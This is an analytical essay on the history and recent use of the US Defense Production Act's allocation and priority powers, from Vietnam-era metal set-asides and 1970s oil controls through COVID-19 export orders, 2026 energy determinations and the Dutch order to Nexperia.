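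A set-aside also limited how much each producer had to supply under rated orders. Suppose a refinery's quota was 290 tons a month and it had already accepted rated orders for 280. If a contractor then ordered 50 tons, the refinery could turn the order down, and the contractor would go to a refinery with room left in its quota. Without quotas, defence buyers might have placed so many orders with one plant that it lost its civilian customers while its competitors kept theirs. Officials did not tell producers which civilian customers should get the rest of the metal.

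By the time of the hearing, more American troops were in South Vietnam than had fought in Korea, and the system covered about $27 billion of defence orders a year. Borum said the country had never before made an effort on this scale without controls on the civilian economy.

Officials avoided those controls partly by working on many individual orders. In eleven months the agency acted on 4,895 cases in which contractors had trouble getting supplies. It also issued 2,865 authorisations for items that ratings did not normally cover, such as machine tools. In the previous fiscal year it had taken only about 3,800 such actions in all. Borum thought this help was perhaps the main reason the government had not needed civilian allocation, though he was describing his own agency's work.

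The help could extend to deciding what a plant made first, as it did with forgings. From around the end of 1965, three plants that worked almost entirely for defence fell behind on their rated orders. Nearly every order in the queue was rated, so ratings could not settle which should come first. Commerce staff visited each plant and listed the orders waiting for each piece of equipment. The Defense Department ranked these orders by urgency, and Commerce issued directives that told the plants what to make first. Staff revised the directives every month until October 1966, when the backlog had shrunk enough for them to go back to handling single cases.

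The military's demand for the defoliant Agent Orange came closer to exhausting civilian supplies. Its two main ingredients, 2,4,5-T and 2,4-D, were also civilian weedkillers, and by June 1967 the armed forces were taking the entire output of 2,4,5-T and about 40% of the 2,4-D. The agency helped to expand production and arranged extra supplies from Canada, while Agriculture Department experts advised civilian users on substitutes. The agency did not have to divide the 2,4,5-T among farmers and other civilian users, because the military was taking all of it.

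Officials did divide some metal between defence and civilian buyers, but it came from government stockpiles. They released 14 million pounds of molybdenum over a year and gave about half of it to firms in hardship, with an emphasis on small businesses. Of 24.5 million pounds of nickel, they kept 10% for hardship cases. They reserved all of a 150,000-ton copper release for defence orders. These decisions resembled those of the old Requirements Committee, except that the government owned the metal, so it needed no power over private firms to distribute it.

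The stockpiles were large because the government had bought heavily during and after the Korean War. When President Kennedy took office in 1961, they held $7.7 billion of materials, $3.3 billion more than the estimated wartime need, according to Bell. The government also kept machine tools in reserve and brought more than 9,000 of them into use for Vietnam. With smaller reserves, it might have had to ration more in the 1960s.

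### From four metals to one kind of machine

The set-asides continued after the war. In July 1984 the Commerce Department merged the Defense Materials System and a companion set of priority rules into the present regulation, the DPAS. The final rule, in the Federal Register (1984), kept set-asides for steel, copper, aluminium and nickel alloys because the department wanted a working mechanism that it could expand quickly in an emergency. Producers could still generally refuse rated orders beyond their quotas, but they now had to accept every DX order, regardless of quota.

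During shortages, suppliers often ration goods among their regular customers without any government order. To stop contractors from using ratings to upset these private arrangements, Commerce proposed letting a supplier refuse a rated order from a buyer it had not served in two years, unless the buyer made certain certifications. Some firms welcomed the idea as protection for long-standing customers. Others warned that it would slow defence orders when supplies were short, and Commerce agreed and dropped the proposal.

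By 2002 the metal set-asides had ended. *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a study by an Air Force lawyer (Ruane, 2002), found that allocation rules remained only for metalworking machines. Ruane added that officials seldom used the power and that the word "allocate" made people think of rationing and sacrifice.

The government had meanwhile shared out one scarce material, ammonium perchlorate, the oxidiser in solid rocket fuel. On 4 May 1988 explosions in Henderson, Nevada, destroyed the plant of one of the country's two producers. *Managing Crises in Defense Industry* (Linke, 1996) reports that Air Force analysts estimated that users needed 60 to 70 million pounds a year and that the surviving plant could make at most 40 million. A group led by the Defense Secretary's office, with members from the armed services and the space agency NASA, decided who would get the available stock. The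 Transportation Department later joined to represent commercial rocket launches.

The sources disagree about the legal basis and the date. Ruane writes that the government used Title I's allocation authority, and Bell writes that President George H. W. Bush used it. Bush took office in January 1989, but GAO's *Solid Rocket Motors* (1988), published that December, reports that the group had already allocated enough oxidiser for space shuttle flights through 1990, so the process began under President Reagan. The group may not have needed many formal orders, because most of the oxidiser went to the government's own rockets. It did not expect the shortage to harm the major users.

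The Act had lapsed during the Gulf War, but officials used priority ratings under President Bush's substitute order to get computers, communications equipment, satellite-based mapping systems and the activated charcoal used in gas masks. Critical shortages did not seriously affect the mobilisation, so officials probably had little need to allocate supplies. Ruane warns against taking much reassurance from this, because the war was short and the forces could draw on stocks built up during the Cold War.

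### Petroleum in the 1970s

The largest American allocation programme since the Korean War rested on a new statute rather than the Defense Production Act. In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States. The next month Congress passed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act, which required the President to allocate crude oil and its products and to control their prices.

Wholesalers and filling stations generally received a fraction of the petrol they had bought in the same month of 1972, and each supplier cut deliveries to all its customers by the same proportion. Farms, the armed forces and emergency services had priority and could get all they currently needed. States kept a small reserve for hardship cases. The rules were meant to protect independent dealers, because large oil companies might otherwise have supplied only their own stations.

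The weakness was that drivers did not buy petrol in the same places as they had in 1972. Suppose a city and a seaside resort had each bought 100,000 gallons in the base month, and supply then fell by 10%. Each would get 90,000 gallons. But people who are worried about finding petrol stay near home, so at the controlled price drivers might now want 105,000 gallons in the city and only 75,000 at the resort. Total demand equals the 180,000 gallons available, but the city is 15,000 gallons short and has queues, while 15,000 gallons go unsold at the resort.

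In the winter of 1974 and again in 1979, after the Iranian revolution, motorists in big cities waited for hours while stations in many rural and holiday areas had fuel to spare. Price ceilings also contributed to the problem, because they kept city stations from bidding for the surplus. Without the ceilings, the fuel would have moved to the cities, though drivers would have paid more for it.

Allocation probably reduced supply as well. In early 1974, refiners with more crude oil than average had to sell some of it to those with less, at a controlled price. A company that bought an expensive foreign cargo could therefore have to sell part of it to a competitor at a loss. This discouraged imports during an embargo, and officials soon had to revise the rule. The wider system of controls lasted until January 1981, when President Reagan ended what remained of it.

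The embargo cut off half of the Defense Department's oil, according to Bell, and the government used Title I of the Defense Production Act to make domestic producers supply the military regardless of their existing contracts. The military also cut its training and flying to save fuel. That same winter, officials used a different law to allocate oil to the rest of the market.

### California's gas in 2001

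The best-known use of the energy power in section 101(c) of the Defense Production Act was in California. In January 2001 Pacific Gas & Electric, the state's largest gas and electric utility, was close to running out of credit, and its suppliers stopped selling it natural gas. About 13 million people depended on that gas. On his last day in office, President Clinton ordered the gas companies to keep selling to the utility under their existing contracts. President George W. Bush extended the order into February, but it lasted only a few weeks in all.

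Baker identifies section 101(c) as the power behind the order. It requires findings that the Energy and Commerce Departments normally made. Energy decided whether supplies were critical and essential, and Commerce decided whether they were scarce. Ruane calls this routine a "kabuki dance" and notes that the two presidents avoided it by making the findings themselves.

The order is a poor example of allocation. It kept gas flowing to a named buyer but did not set how much each use or region could have. It also addressed mainly a credit problem, since the suppliers had gas but doubted that the utility could pay. An ordinary rating might not have solved that, because Commerce's rules for industrial goods let a supplier refuse even a rated order from a buyer that cannot meet the supplier's usual payment terms.

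Some commentators objected that Congress had meant the Act for military needs, not for a utility's finances. Ruane replies that an energy crisis can also threaten national security. Congress had created a separate power for energy in 1975, so the objection was a better policy argument than a legal one.

### Which explanations fit the record

The allocation power probably fell into disuse mainly because the armed forces no longer needed enough of any basic material to justify rationing the rest. Defence spending fell from about 14% of national output in 1953 to about 9% at the height of the Vietnam War and about 5% at the time of the Gulf War. The figures for metals show the change more clearly. Defence set-asides in 1967 came to about 6% of steel and 13% of aluminium, whereas the military took 55% of carbon steel and 78% of aluminium in 1944.

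The exceptions also fit this explanation. Copper and nickel had the largest set-asides in 1967, and they were among the metals that officials shared out from the stockpile with rules for hardship. For goods such as rocket oxidiser and 2,4,5-T, the government took most or all of the supply and had few civilian buyers to ration, or nothing left to give them. General allocation is most useful when defence takes a large share but many civilian users still have to divide a substantial remainder. The country was in that position in 1951 but rarely afterwards.

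Civilian shortages continued, which is further evidence that military demand was the deciding factor. In 1975 Leslie Bray, director of the federal Office of Preparedness, told Congress that many goods had become scarce, most notably steel. Yet, as Bell recounts, officials were using the Act's priority system less because military needs had declined.

A related explanation is that priority orders were enough. For defence buyers this was mostly true, at least with set-asides and a large staff behind the ratings. Borum testified that recent shortages of cadmium, molybdenum, magnesium, mercury and platinum had not affected defence production, because civilian users had absorbed them. Around 1980 Lockheed, working on a secret Air Force project, used a single rating to get a complex machine tool that took two years to build. The manufacturer had nearly finished one for Rolls-Royce and had to supply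 it to Lockheed instead. Rolls-Royce cancelled its order, worth $625,000.

But priorities did not always work. In a 1978 report on the priorities system, GAO repeated its earlier finding that shortages of steel, aluminium, castings, forgings and electronic components had delayed some vital federal programmes. The forging plants had needed directives for months. Officials relied on narrow allocation orders and stockpiles as well as ratings, and civilians with unrated orders bore most of the remaining shortage.

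The association with price control also mattered, but judging by the dates, unpopularity probably did more to prevent a revival of allocation than to cause its original decline. Businesses had called economic controls "un-American" in 1951, and Eisenhower campaigned against them the next year. People continued to link allocation with price control for decades. Senator Phil Gramm, who chaired the committee in charge of the Act in 2001, was among those who said that President Nixon had used it to freeze wages and prices. As Ruane points out, Nixon had relied on another law, the Economic Stabilization Act of 1970. The petrol queues can only have made allocation less popular, but by then officials had not divided a civilian market in metal for twenty years. The metal set-asides were still in the rules in 1984, three years after the oil controls ended.

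Congress also contributed to the disuse by letting the Defense Production Act's companion titles lapse in 1953. After that, an official who allocated materials in a civilian market could do little about the price increases that followed. (Bell dates the lapse to 1955, but Brown and Else (2014), of the Congressional Research Service, give the dates in the statute, 30 April and 30 June 1953.) The 1973 oil law supports this explanation, because Congress wanted allocation and price control together and the Act no longer offered both.

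Congress also added the scarcity finding in those years, but it is harder to blame for the disuse. Borum spoke of avoiding controls as an achievement, and he did not describe a case in which officials wanted to control a civilian market but could not justify it. In a war that already required troops from a divided public, an administration had good political reasons not to ration copper to appliance makers, whatever the statute said.

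Baker suggests two other reasons. One is that the power is so broad that presidents and their advisers may hesitate to use it. This explanation is more convincing for recent decades than for the 1960s, when officials used set-asides routinely and the Korean War controls were only a dozen years old. The other is that the government can often get what it wants without using the power, because firms know it exists.

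The Vietnam War offers a fair test of that second idea, because the Commerce Department tried persuasion on two related industries during the same build-up. Officials called in the leading textile manufacturers, who moved enough capacity from civilian to military cloth to meet the required dates without directives. Clothing firms were less willing. Many were small, few had the machinery for military uniforms, and civilian demand was at a record level. Meetings and "moral suasion" worked on some, but the department still had to issue 29 directives. The threat of an order seems to work best on a few large firms that can spare the capacity. The threat's overall importance is hard to measure, because a firm that complies after a telephone call may leave no record.

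The last explanation, that the government lost the people, data and rules it would need, cannot account for how the disuse began, because this loss had not yet happened in 1967. Borum's agency then had 26 industry divisions and had analysed about 100 products or industries in the previous year. It also had 1,435 executives, mostly from industry, trained to join the government in an emergency. Its staff were under strain, but they were far better prepared to allocate materials than their successors would be, and they still chose not to do it.

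The gradual loss of the oversight, rules and reserve staff that supported allocation helps explain why the disuse lasted. Congress stopped funding its joint committee on defence production after 1977, which ended the regular hearings that make the Vietnam years so well documented. The metal set-asides were gone from the regulation by 2002, and by 2020, according to Bell, no federal agency had an executive reserve. By then, an official who wanted to divide a scarce material would have had to assemble the staff and figures during the shortage.

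## What has been ordered since 2020

When the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States, the Defense Production Act office at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had four full-time employees. It borrowed 26 more from elsewhere in FEMA and from the defence and health departments, many of whom first needed training in the Act, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). With this staff, FEMA issued and ran the only allocation order that GAO found for fiscal years 2018 to 2024.

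FEMA issued the order before publishing the general rules that section 101(d) of the Act requires. It published those rules, the *Emergency Management Priorities and Allocations System (EMPAS)* (2020), on 13 May 2020, five weeks after the order took effect.

### How the order on masks and gloves worked

From 7 April 2020, under FEMA's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020), nobody could export five kinds of protective equipment without the agency's approval:

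- N95 respirators, which filter out at least 95% of airborne particles
- other disposable filtering respirators
- reusable respirators with a flexible facepiece, and their filters
- surgical masks
- surgical and examination gloves

President Trump had asked for the order four days earlier, in a memorandum aimed at brokers and distributors who might divert equipment overseas. His scarcity finding of 18 March already covered all the health and medical resources needed to fight the virus, including protective equipment and ventilators, so FEMA did not have to justify each of the five items separately.

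Customs officers searched electronic export filings for covered goods, held the shipments and sent the details to FEMA. A working group from FEMA, Customs and the State and Commerce Departments then reviewed each case. FEMA's *FAQ on Allocation Order Regarding Exports of Scarce PPE and Exemptions* (2020), a draft fact sheet, gave a target of answering the owner within 72 hours of holding a shipment.

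FEMA could buy the goods with a rated order, return them for sale in the United States, or allow their export. It could also split a shipment. If a distributor was sending 500,000 gloves to Brazil, for example, FEMA might buy 200,000, return 100,000 to the domestic market and allow the rest to be exported. In deciding, it considered domestic need, disruption to supply chains, possible hoarding or price-gouging, the quantity and quality of the goods, humanitarian concerns and foreign relations.

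The original order had one exemption, for American manufacturers that had supplied foreign customers continuously since at least 1 January 2020. They could keep exporting to those customers without waiting for FEMA's review if at least 80% of their domestic output of the item had gone to American buyers over the previous twelve months.

On 21 April, FEMA added ten more exemptions. They included shipments to Canada and Mexico, charitable donations, goods passing through the country, and transfers from American companies to their own plants abroad. Exporters could also ship parts for medical kits abroad if a foreign plant would assemble the kits and send them back. For five of the ten exemptions, the exporter had to file a letter certifying the purpose of the shipment.

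FEMA exempted Canada and Mexico partly because American industry depended on factories and food suppliers there, which might close if their workers had no masks. With the exemptions, the order applied mainly to commercial exporters without long-standing foreign business, which were probably the firms most likely to chase high prices abroad. FEMA could still waive any exemption and review the shipment it covered.

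An exporter that broke the order faced the Act's usual penalties and, under a separate law on unlawful exports, up to ten years in prison. The second penalty would not have applied to an allocation order confined to the domestic market.

FEMA extended the order twice, first to 31 December 2020 and then to 30 June 2021. The Federal Register's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce and Critical Health and Medical Resources* (2020) explains that the December version added syringes and hypodermic needles because officials expected flu and COVID-19 vaccinations to use more of them than the country could supply. By then the list also covered surgical N95s, surgical masks, nitrile gloves and certain surgical gowns, according to OR Manager, a publication for operating-room managers. Under the time limits proposed in H.R. 7688, an order that long would have needed the one extension the bill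 allows.

### Allocation in law, export control in practice

FEMA called the measure an allocation order, while Arnold & Porter's *For Domestic Use Only* (2020), a law firm's advice to clients, called it a novel export restriction. Legally it was an allocation order, because FEMA issued it under section 101 of the Act, relied on a scarcity finding, and reserved goods for one broad use, consumption in the United States.

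In practice, the order was closer to an export control. It set no quantities and did not choose among American users. If FEMA sent masks back to the domestic market, for example, the order did not determine which hospitals or nursing homes should get them. The War Production Board's committee had made that kind of decision for steel every quarter.

Officials did try to steer supplies around the country by other means. FEMA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Pandemic* (2020) describes a group of experts from several agencies who used data on shortages to recommend where limited medical supplies should go. FEMA also flew in equipment from overseas manufacturers and sent it to areas of need. The government could decide where to send goods it had bought because it owned them, much as it had done with stockpiled nickel in the 1960s.

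Cecire (2025) writes in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization* that the government used the allocation power to redirect protective equipment and medical devices to areas of critical need. He adds that reports of federal intervention in private and state supply chains caused controversy. The April order supports only part of this account, because it deals with exports. Officials who redirected goods inside the country probably relied on purchases and rated orders.

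It is hard to tell how much the order increased domestic supply. In September 2020, five months after it took effect, FEMA still had open requests from states and other authorities for 2.7 million medical N95s, 15.8 million surgical masks and 149.3 million nitrile gloves, according to GAO. The United States imported almost all its nitrile gloves, so there was little domestic production that export limits could keep at home.

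The administration also came close to issuing directives to meat companies. On 28 April 2020, as outbreaks closed processing plants, President Trump told the Agriculture Department to use its powers under the Act. The department then sent letters directing plants to stay open or reopen under federal health guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*. A directive could have required the same, but GAO did not count these letters as an allocation order. A meat company that relied on a letter would probably have had a weaker claim to the Act's legal protection than a company with a formal order.

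The government also used the Act's ban on hoarding, section 102, which, unlike the export order, applied to people who stockpiled goods inside the country. In March 2020 the health department designated 15 categories of medical goods under the ban, and federal prosecutors charged three people in late April.

### Priority orders for ventilators, respirators and vaccines

Officials relied on priority orders far more than on allocation. GAO counted 73 rated contracts and orders for the pandemic between March 2020 and September 2021:

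| Type of supply | Rated contracts and orders |
| --- | --- |
| Respirators, ventilators and similar equipment | 25 |
| Supplies for making or giving vaccines | 20 |
| Vaccines and treatments | 17 |
| Tests and related supplies | 11 |

In the first months, most ratings went to protective equipment and ventilators. From the summer of 2020, they shifted towards vaccines, treatments and tests.

Nine contracts initially covered about 181,000 ventilators and cost $2.3 billion, including accessories. Nearly 80,000 were to come from two partnerships, General Electric with Ford and Ventec Life Systems with General Motors. Each paired a medical firm that knew how to build ventilators with a car company that had spare capacity.

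Ratings helped these partnerships get parts ahead of other buyers but could not create the spare factories or expertise. The health department later cut the number of ventilators in two contracts because demand had fallen. Most ventilators ordered under rated contracts had arrived by the end of September 2020.

Twelve more contracts and orders covered about 889 million respirators. FEMA had received 166.5 million of its share by 10 September. A White House task force made the final decision on most requests to use the Act. In expedited cases, a request went ahead unless the task force objected within one hour. The task force was supposed to consider how much a manufacturer could make, which hospitals it already supplied, and whether states were trying to buy from it.

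### What the ratings displaced

An hour is little time to work out who else needs a product, and the effects could appear several steps down the supply chain, as they did in the rush for meltblown fabric. Officials eased that shortage without ranking the ventilator and respirator companies by helping them find other suppliers and other ways to make the fabric.

The health department then drew up a template for checking how a proposed rating might affect other contracts. Agencies also began meeting regularly to compare their plans. They discussed whether rated orders of liquid oxygen for hospitals would leave too little for water treatment plants and space launches, and whether there would be enough resin for both syringes and fire hoses.

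Patients with thyroid eye disease faced a shortage of the drug Tepezza because vaccine production took the slots a plant would have used to fill Tepezza vials.

The rating put the vaccine orders first, and the plant scheduled everything else around them. No official had to decide that vaccines mattered more than Tepezza, or how many production slots they should take from it. Section 707 would also have protected the plant from a claim by Tepezza's maker.

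Under an allocation order, officials would have had to compare the vaccines with the drugs that lost filling slots to them. They would almost certainly still have favoured vaccines, since the pandemic had killed more than 300,000 Americans by late December 2020. But they might have spread the lost slots across several drugs or filling plants, so that patients with one disease bore less of the loss. To do that, someone in government would have needed to know each drug's stocks, filling needs and alternatives. With the staff available in 2020, probably nobody could have done this quickly.

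Some vaccine makers anticipated the problem. One told GAO that priority ratings could reduce supplies for other lifesaving products, such as the seasonal flu vaccine.

### How much the Act sped things up

Most of the firms GAO interviewed said ratings got them materials sooner. One respirator company used its rating to obtain meltblown fabric in time to meet its delivery date, and vaccine makers said ratings kept their supplies steady. But GAO heard from only six vaccine manufacturers and six other companies, and says the second group does not represent the industry. All twelve had benefited from the programmes, and the sample did not include the firms whose orders they had displaced.

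Production figures are more concrete, but they mostly measure the effect of funding. A rating could secure fabric for a production line but did not cover the cost of the line. American output of N95s rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021. Four federally funded projects added more than 50 million a month, or a little over a fifth of the increase, and manufacturers' own investments contributed to the rest.

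Most of the federal money for expanding medical production came from outside the Act. Of 60 projects, worth about $3.1 billion, only six used Title III, and they accounted for about $200 million. Five of the six companies GAO interviewed about this funding said it let them expand faster than they could have alone. Three said they would not have invested without it.

In response to the pandemic, Congress gave the Defense Department $1 billion for purchases under the Act. The department first planned to spend about three-quarters of it on health resources, but then put $688 million into the defence industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act (DPA)*.

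Independent assessments are less favourable than the companies' accounts. Cecire considers the pandemic response the widest use of the Act since the Korean War, but finds that agencies applied it inconsistently and coordinated its use unevenly. Another Congressional Research Service report, *COVID-19 and Domestic PPE Production*, found that the government appeared to use the Act selectively for protective equipment, and that poor data made supply chains hard to assess. The federal procurement database had no field for recording whether a contract was rated.

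Ratings probably sped up deliveries for the firms that held them. How much they increased total supply is much less certain, because their effect is hard to separate from the effects of large government purchases, private investment and high demand.

### Which powers presidents have used since 2022

The main actions since 2022 rest on quite different powers:

| Date | Action | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
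| 2022 | Priority orders for infant formula | Title I, priority |
| February 2026 | Agriculture Department receives powers over phosphorus and glyphosate | Title I, delegation |
| March 2026 | Energy Department can use the energy power on its own | Title I, delegation |
| March 2026 | Order to Sable Offshore to resume pumping oil | Title I, order to one firm |
| April 2026 | Five determinations on energy supply | Title III, funding |
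| June 2026 | Voluntary agreements among munitions suppliers | Title VII |
| October 2026 | $150 million for petrol and diesel production | Title III, funding |

In the infant formula shortage of 2022, the Biden administration used the priority power in Title I, not the allocation power.

A rating could put a manufacturer ahead of other buyers of the same ingredients, but it could not determine which shops or states got the formula.

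The March 2026 energy order changed who could use section 101(c). The Federation of American Scientists describes the order as a power over contracts and allocation under Title I, which fits better than Roll Call's description of it as letting the Energy Secretary offer financial incentives. The incentives came from separate determinations in April. Title I would also let the government make manufacturers serve domestic customers before foreign ones, so officials could in principle treat transformers as FEMA treated masks.

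On 20 April President Trump issued five determinations under section 303 of Title III, covering the electricity grid, coal, natural gas, petroleum, and large-scale energy projects. For each, he had to find that the resource was essential to national defence and that industry could not supply it in time without help. The Energy Department could then support companies through purchases, purchase commitments and other funding, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

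CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reports that on 22 October President Trump announced $150 million in financial support to raise petrol and diesel output and try to lower prices, and that experts were sceptical. Money spent on refinery equipment would take time to affect what drivers pay.

The munitions action came after the war with Iran, which had strained American stocks of interceptor missiles and other weapons, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In a memorandum of 11 June, President Trump called for voluntary agreements among suppliers to deal with limited capacity, slow-to-make parts and other bottlenecks. Without Title VII's antitrust protection, rival companies would risk breaking the law by coordinating production.

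Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial base policy, said the agreements would let firms "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). FEMA had set up a similar agreement in August 2020, with working groups on protective equipment, medical devices, test kits, drugs and medical gases.

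Firms can use such an agreement to allocate some resources without a government order. Suppose two missile makers need rocket motors from a plant that can supply only one of them on time. With officials present, they might agree that the maker of the more urgent missile gets its motors first. But the firms must consent, and a company that expects to lose from the deal has little reason to do so.

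### Whether anyone issued an allocation order in 2025 or 2026

The government appears to have issued no order in either year that divided a scarce supply among competing uses. GAO's count ends with fiscal 2024, so there is no official total for the period since, and this conclusion is based on the individual actions.

The February 2026 order on phosphorus came close to allocating it, but only delegated the power to do so and set no amounts for weapons, chips or weedkiller. The March order on energy also only delegated authority. Neither the April determinations nor the October funding required a firm to supply anyone.

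The order to Sable Offshore is the hardest to classify. It required the company to take a stated action, as a directive does, so it may count as an allocation order in form. But its purpose was to get oil flowing from the company's California operation, and it did not decide which buyers should get the oil. If it is classed as allocation, it should therefore be classed as a directive to produce, which is very different from the wartime division of steel and copper.

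### Whether the Act has become a general economic tool

Critics of the recent actions mostly object to Title III. Using defence funding to lower petrol prices is good evidence for Grabow's charge that the Act has become a general tool of economic intervention.

Roll Call's reporting on where the money went adds a more partisan concern. In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, officials announced several projects alongside Republican politicians in contested races:

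- Representative Mike Lawler, whose New York race forecasters rated a toss-up, attended the announcement of money for a gas pipeline he supported.
- Representative John McGuire attended the announcement of up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. Forecasters thought he was potentially vulnerable but likely to win.
- Vice President JD Vance announced support for expanding a refinery in Texas while campaigning for Ken Paxton, the Republican in a close Senate race.

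This pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that officials chose the projects to win votes. The administration had favoured fossil fuels long before October, and politicians of both parties like to appear at announcements of federal money. A better test would compare the chosen projects with those the department turned down, to see whether similar projects in safe Democratic districts were less likely to be chosen.

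Congress made such favouritism easier by providing $1 billion with almost no instructions. Republicans approved the money through a special budget procedure and left out further directions to avoid breaking its rules. The Energy Department has since said the money is for energy projects critical to national security. According to Roll Call, the White House and Republican lawmakers had fossil fuel projects in mind, but that purpose was not written into the statute.

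The Federation of American Scientists makes the best case for part of the programme. The United States is short of transformers and circuit breakers, buyers wait a long time for them, and the country depends heavily on imports. Manufacturers may hesitate to build new plants if they are unsure that demand will last, and public funding or a promise to buy can reduce that risk. President Biden made similar determinations in June 2022, including for transformers, so the concern about the grid is not just a pretext for one party's preferences.

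The Federation is more cautious about the other determinations. It doubts that the government can expand gas, coal, petroleum, the grid and large energy projects all at once, and says the necessary staff and money are not yet in place. It also expects the programme to leave out wind and solar, because one of the determinations relies on an emergency declaration that cites "intermittent" energy supply as a problem. That makes it harder to defend the whole programme as a neutral response to shortages.

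Cecire defends broad use on different grounds. He thinks the Act's wider use since the pandemic may be closer to its original purpose of mobilising the civilian economy than decades of routine Pentagon contracting were. But he also finds that the government lacks the organisation to use the Act well, and suggests that Congress clarify whether it is for emergencies or everyday policy.

The critics are right that the Act now funds ordinary economic policy, and Roll Call's examples are good reason to demand clearer rules for choosing projects. The case for supporting transformer production is still strong, because transformers are scarce and new plants take years to build, but it does not justify every project that an administration can connect to energy security.

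A loose definition of national defence would do more harm under Title I, because a firm can refuse a grant but not an allocation order.

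## Comparable powers in Europe, Asia and Canada

Many other industrial countries have laws for directing private firms in an emergency. These laws differ in what triggers them, what the government can order, whom it compensates and whether officials have used them in peacetime. In most of these countries, the government gets its strongest powers only after a formal declaration of crisis. The Netherlands and Britain are exceptions, and in 2025 each gave orders to a Chinese-owned manufacturer without declaring an emergency. These orders were closer to directives than to allocations, because neither government divided a scarce supply among buyers.

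### The Dutch order to Nexperia

The Dutch Goods Availability Act dates from the Korean War. The original text, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), let a minister order anyone who holds goods to leave them as and where they are, make specified changes to them, not use them up without permission, or keep them in good repair. "Goods" includes land and intangible property, so an order can cover patents as well as machines. The 1952 text required the state to compensate holders for their losses and set a maximum penalty of two years in prison or a fine of 100,000 guilders for deliberate disobedience.

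None of these orders determines whom a firm must supply. Other Dutch laws cover that, according to *Bevoegdhedenschema 9*, a handbook from the country's public-safety institute (ten Dam, Daniels and Brainich, 2025). Under the Distribution Act, for example, the economics minister could ration goods and require firms to produce or deliver them. But the government would first have to activate the rationing powers by royal decree, and it has never brought the Act's emergency provisions into force. The Goods Availability Act is for the period before an emergency, and a minister can use it without a decree.

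The Act originally required war, the threat of war or related exceptional circumstances. A minister can now act if he thinks an order is necessary to keep goods available in preparation for emergencies. In his replies to the parliamentary questions in Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues' *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), Vincent Karremans, then economics minister, said that a serious threat to Dutch economic security can count as an emergency. He added that no specific emergency has to be in sight, as long as one is imaginable.

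Karremans was the first minister to use the Act, on 30 September 2025. His order went to Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech had held a majority stake since 2019. According to the official timeline (Karremans, 2025, *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn*), the ministry had been discussing security concerns with Nexperia since late 2023. On 18 September 2025 it received the first reports that money, technology and intellectual property were moving to a foreign company that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, controlled and largely owned. It also learned of advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites.

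According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. Normal production could continue. In an October letter, Karremans told parliament that he could block decisions that might harm the company's production capacity, its knowledge or its future in Europe (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). He also said he had acted without instructions from any other country. Some suspicion of US involvement was natural, because the day before the order the United States had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Wingtech was on the blacklist.

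Zhang lost control of Nexperia through a separate court case. On 1 October several of its directors petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. The court suspended Zhang almost at once. After a hearing the following week, it appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and transferred all but one of the company's shares to a custodian.

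### The shortage and the continuing dispute

On 4 October China imposed an export control that applied only to Nexperia and required its Chinese sites to get a licence for deliveries to customers. The control was effective because Nexperia makes its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, but cuts, packages and tests the chips in China, Malaysia and the Philippines. One Chinese plant, in Dongguan, had handled about 70% of the company's shipments before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

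Karremans told parliament in a second letter on 19 November that uncertainty and long waits for licences had left customers short of chips and halted production at some companies (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). Honda, for example, stopped work at a car plant in Mexico in late October. These chips are cheap, but a carmaker cannot finish a car without them and needs time to test and approve a substitute. In late October Nexperia's Dutch management also stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the plant had not paid for them, and after that export licences alone could not restore the old supply chain.

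The United States and China announced on 1 November that they had agreed that exports of the chips would resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. He said that China appeared to be granting licences, that a suspension would help the talks, that the court's measures were still in place, and that Nexperia no longer showed signs of the conduct that had led to the order. The company still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. The order could last at most a year, so it should have run out by the end of September 2026.

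The dispute over Nexperia has outlasted the order. In July 2026 the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed that the companies should settle it through consultation (Wang 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*), but both sides went to court instead. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others for carrying out the Dutch measures (Zhang 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China (Li 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). By September Nexperia's Chinese arm had found other sources of wafers and resumed work in Dongguan.

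On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's Chinese arm to stop interfering in the business (Reuters, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026). Penalties can reach €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Nexperia's court-appointed overseers plan to ask investors whether they would buy a stake. Wingtech says the overseers have proposed separating the Chinese operations, but the overseers deny planning to divide the company (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

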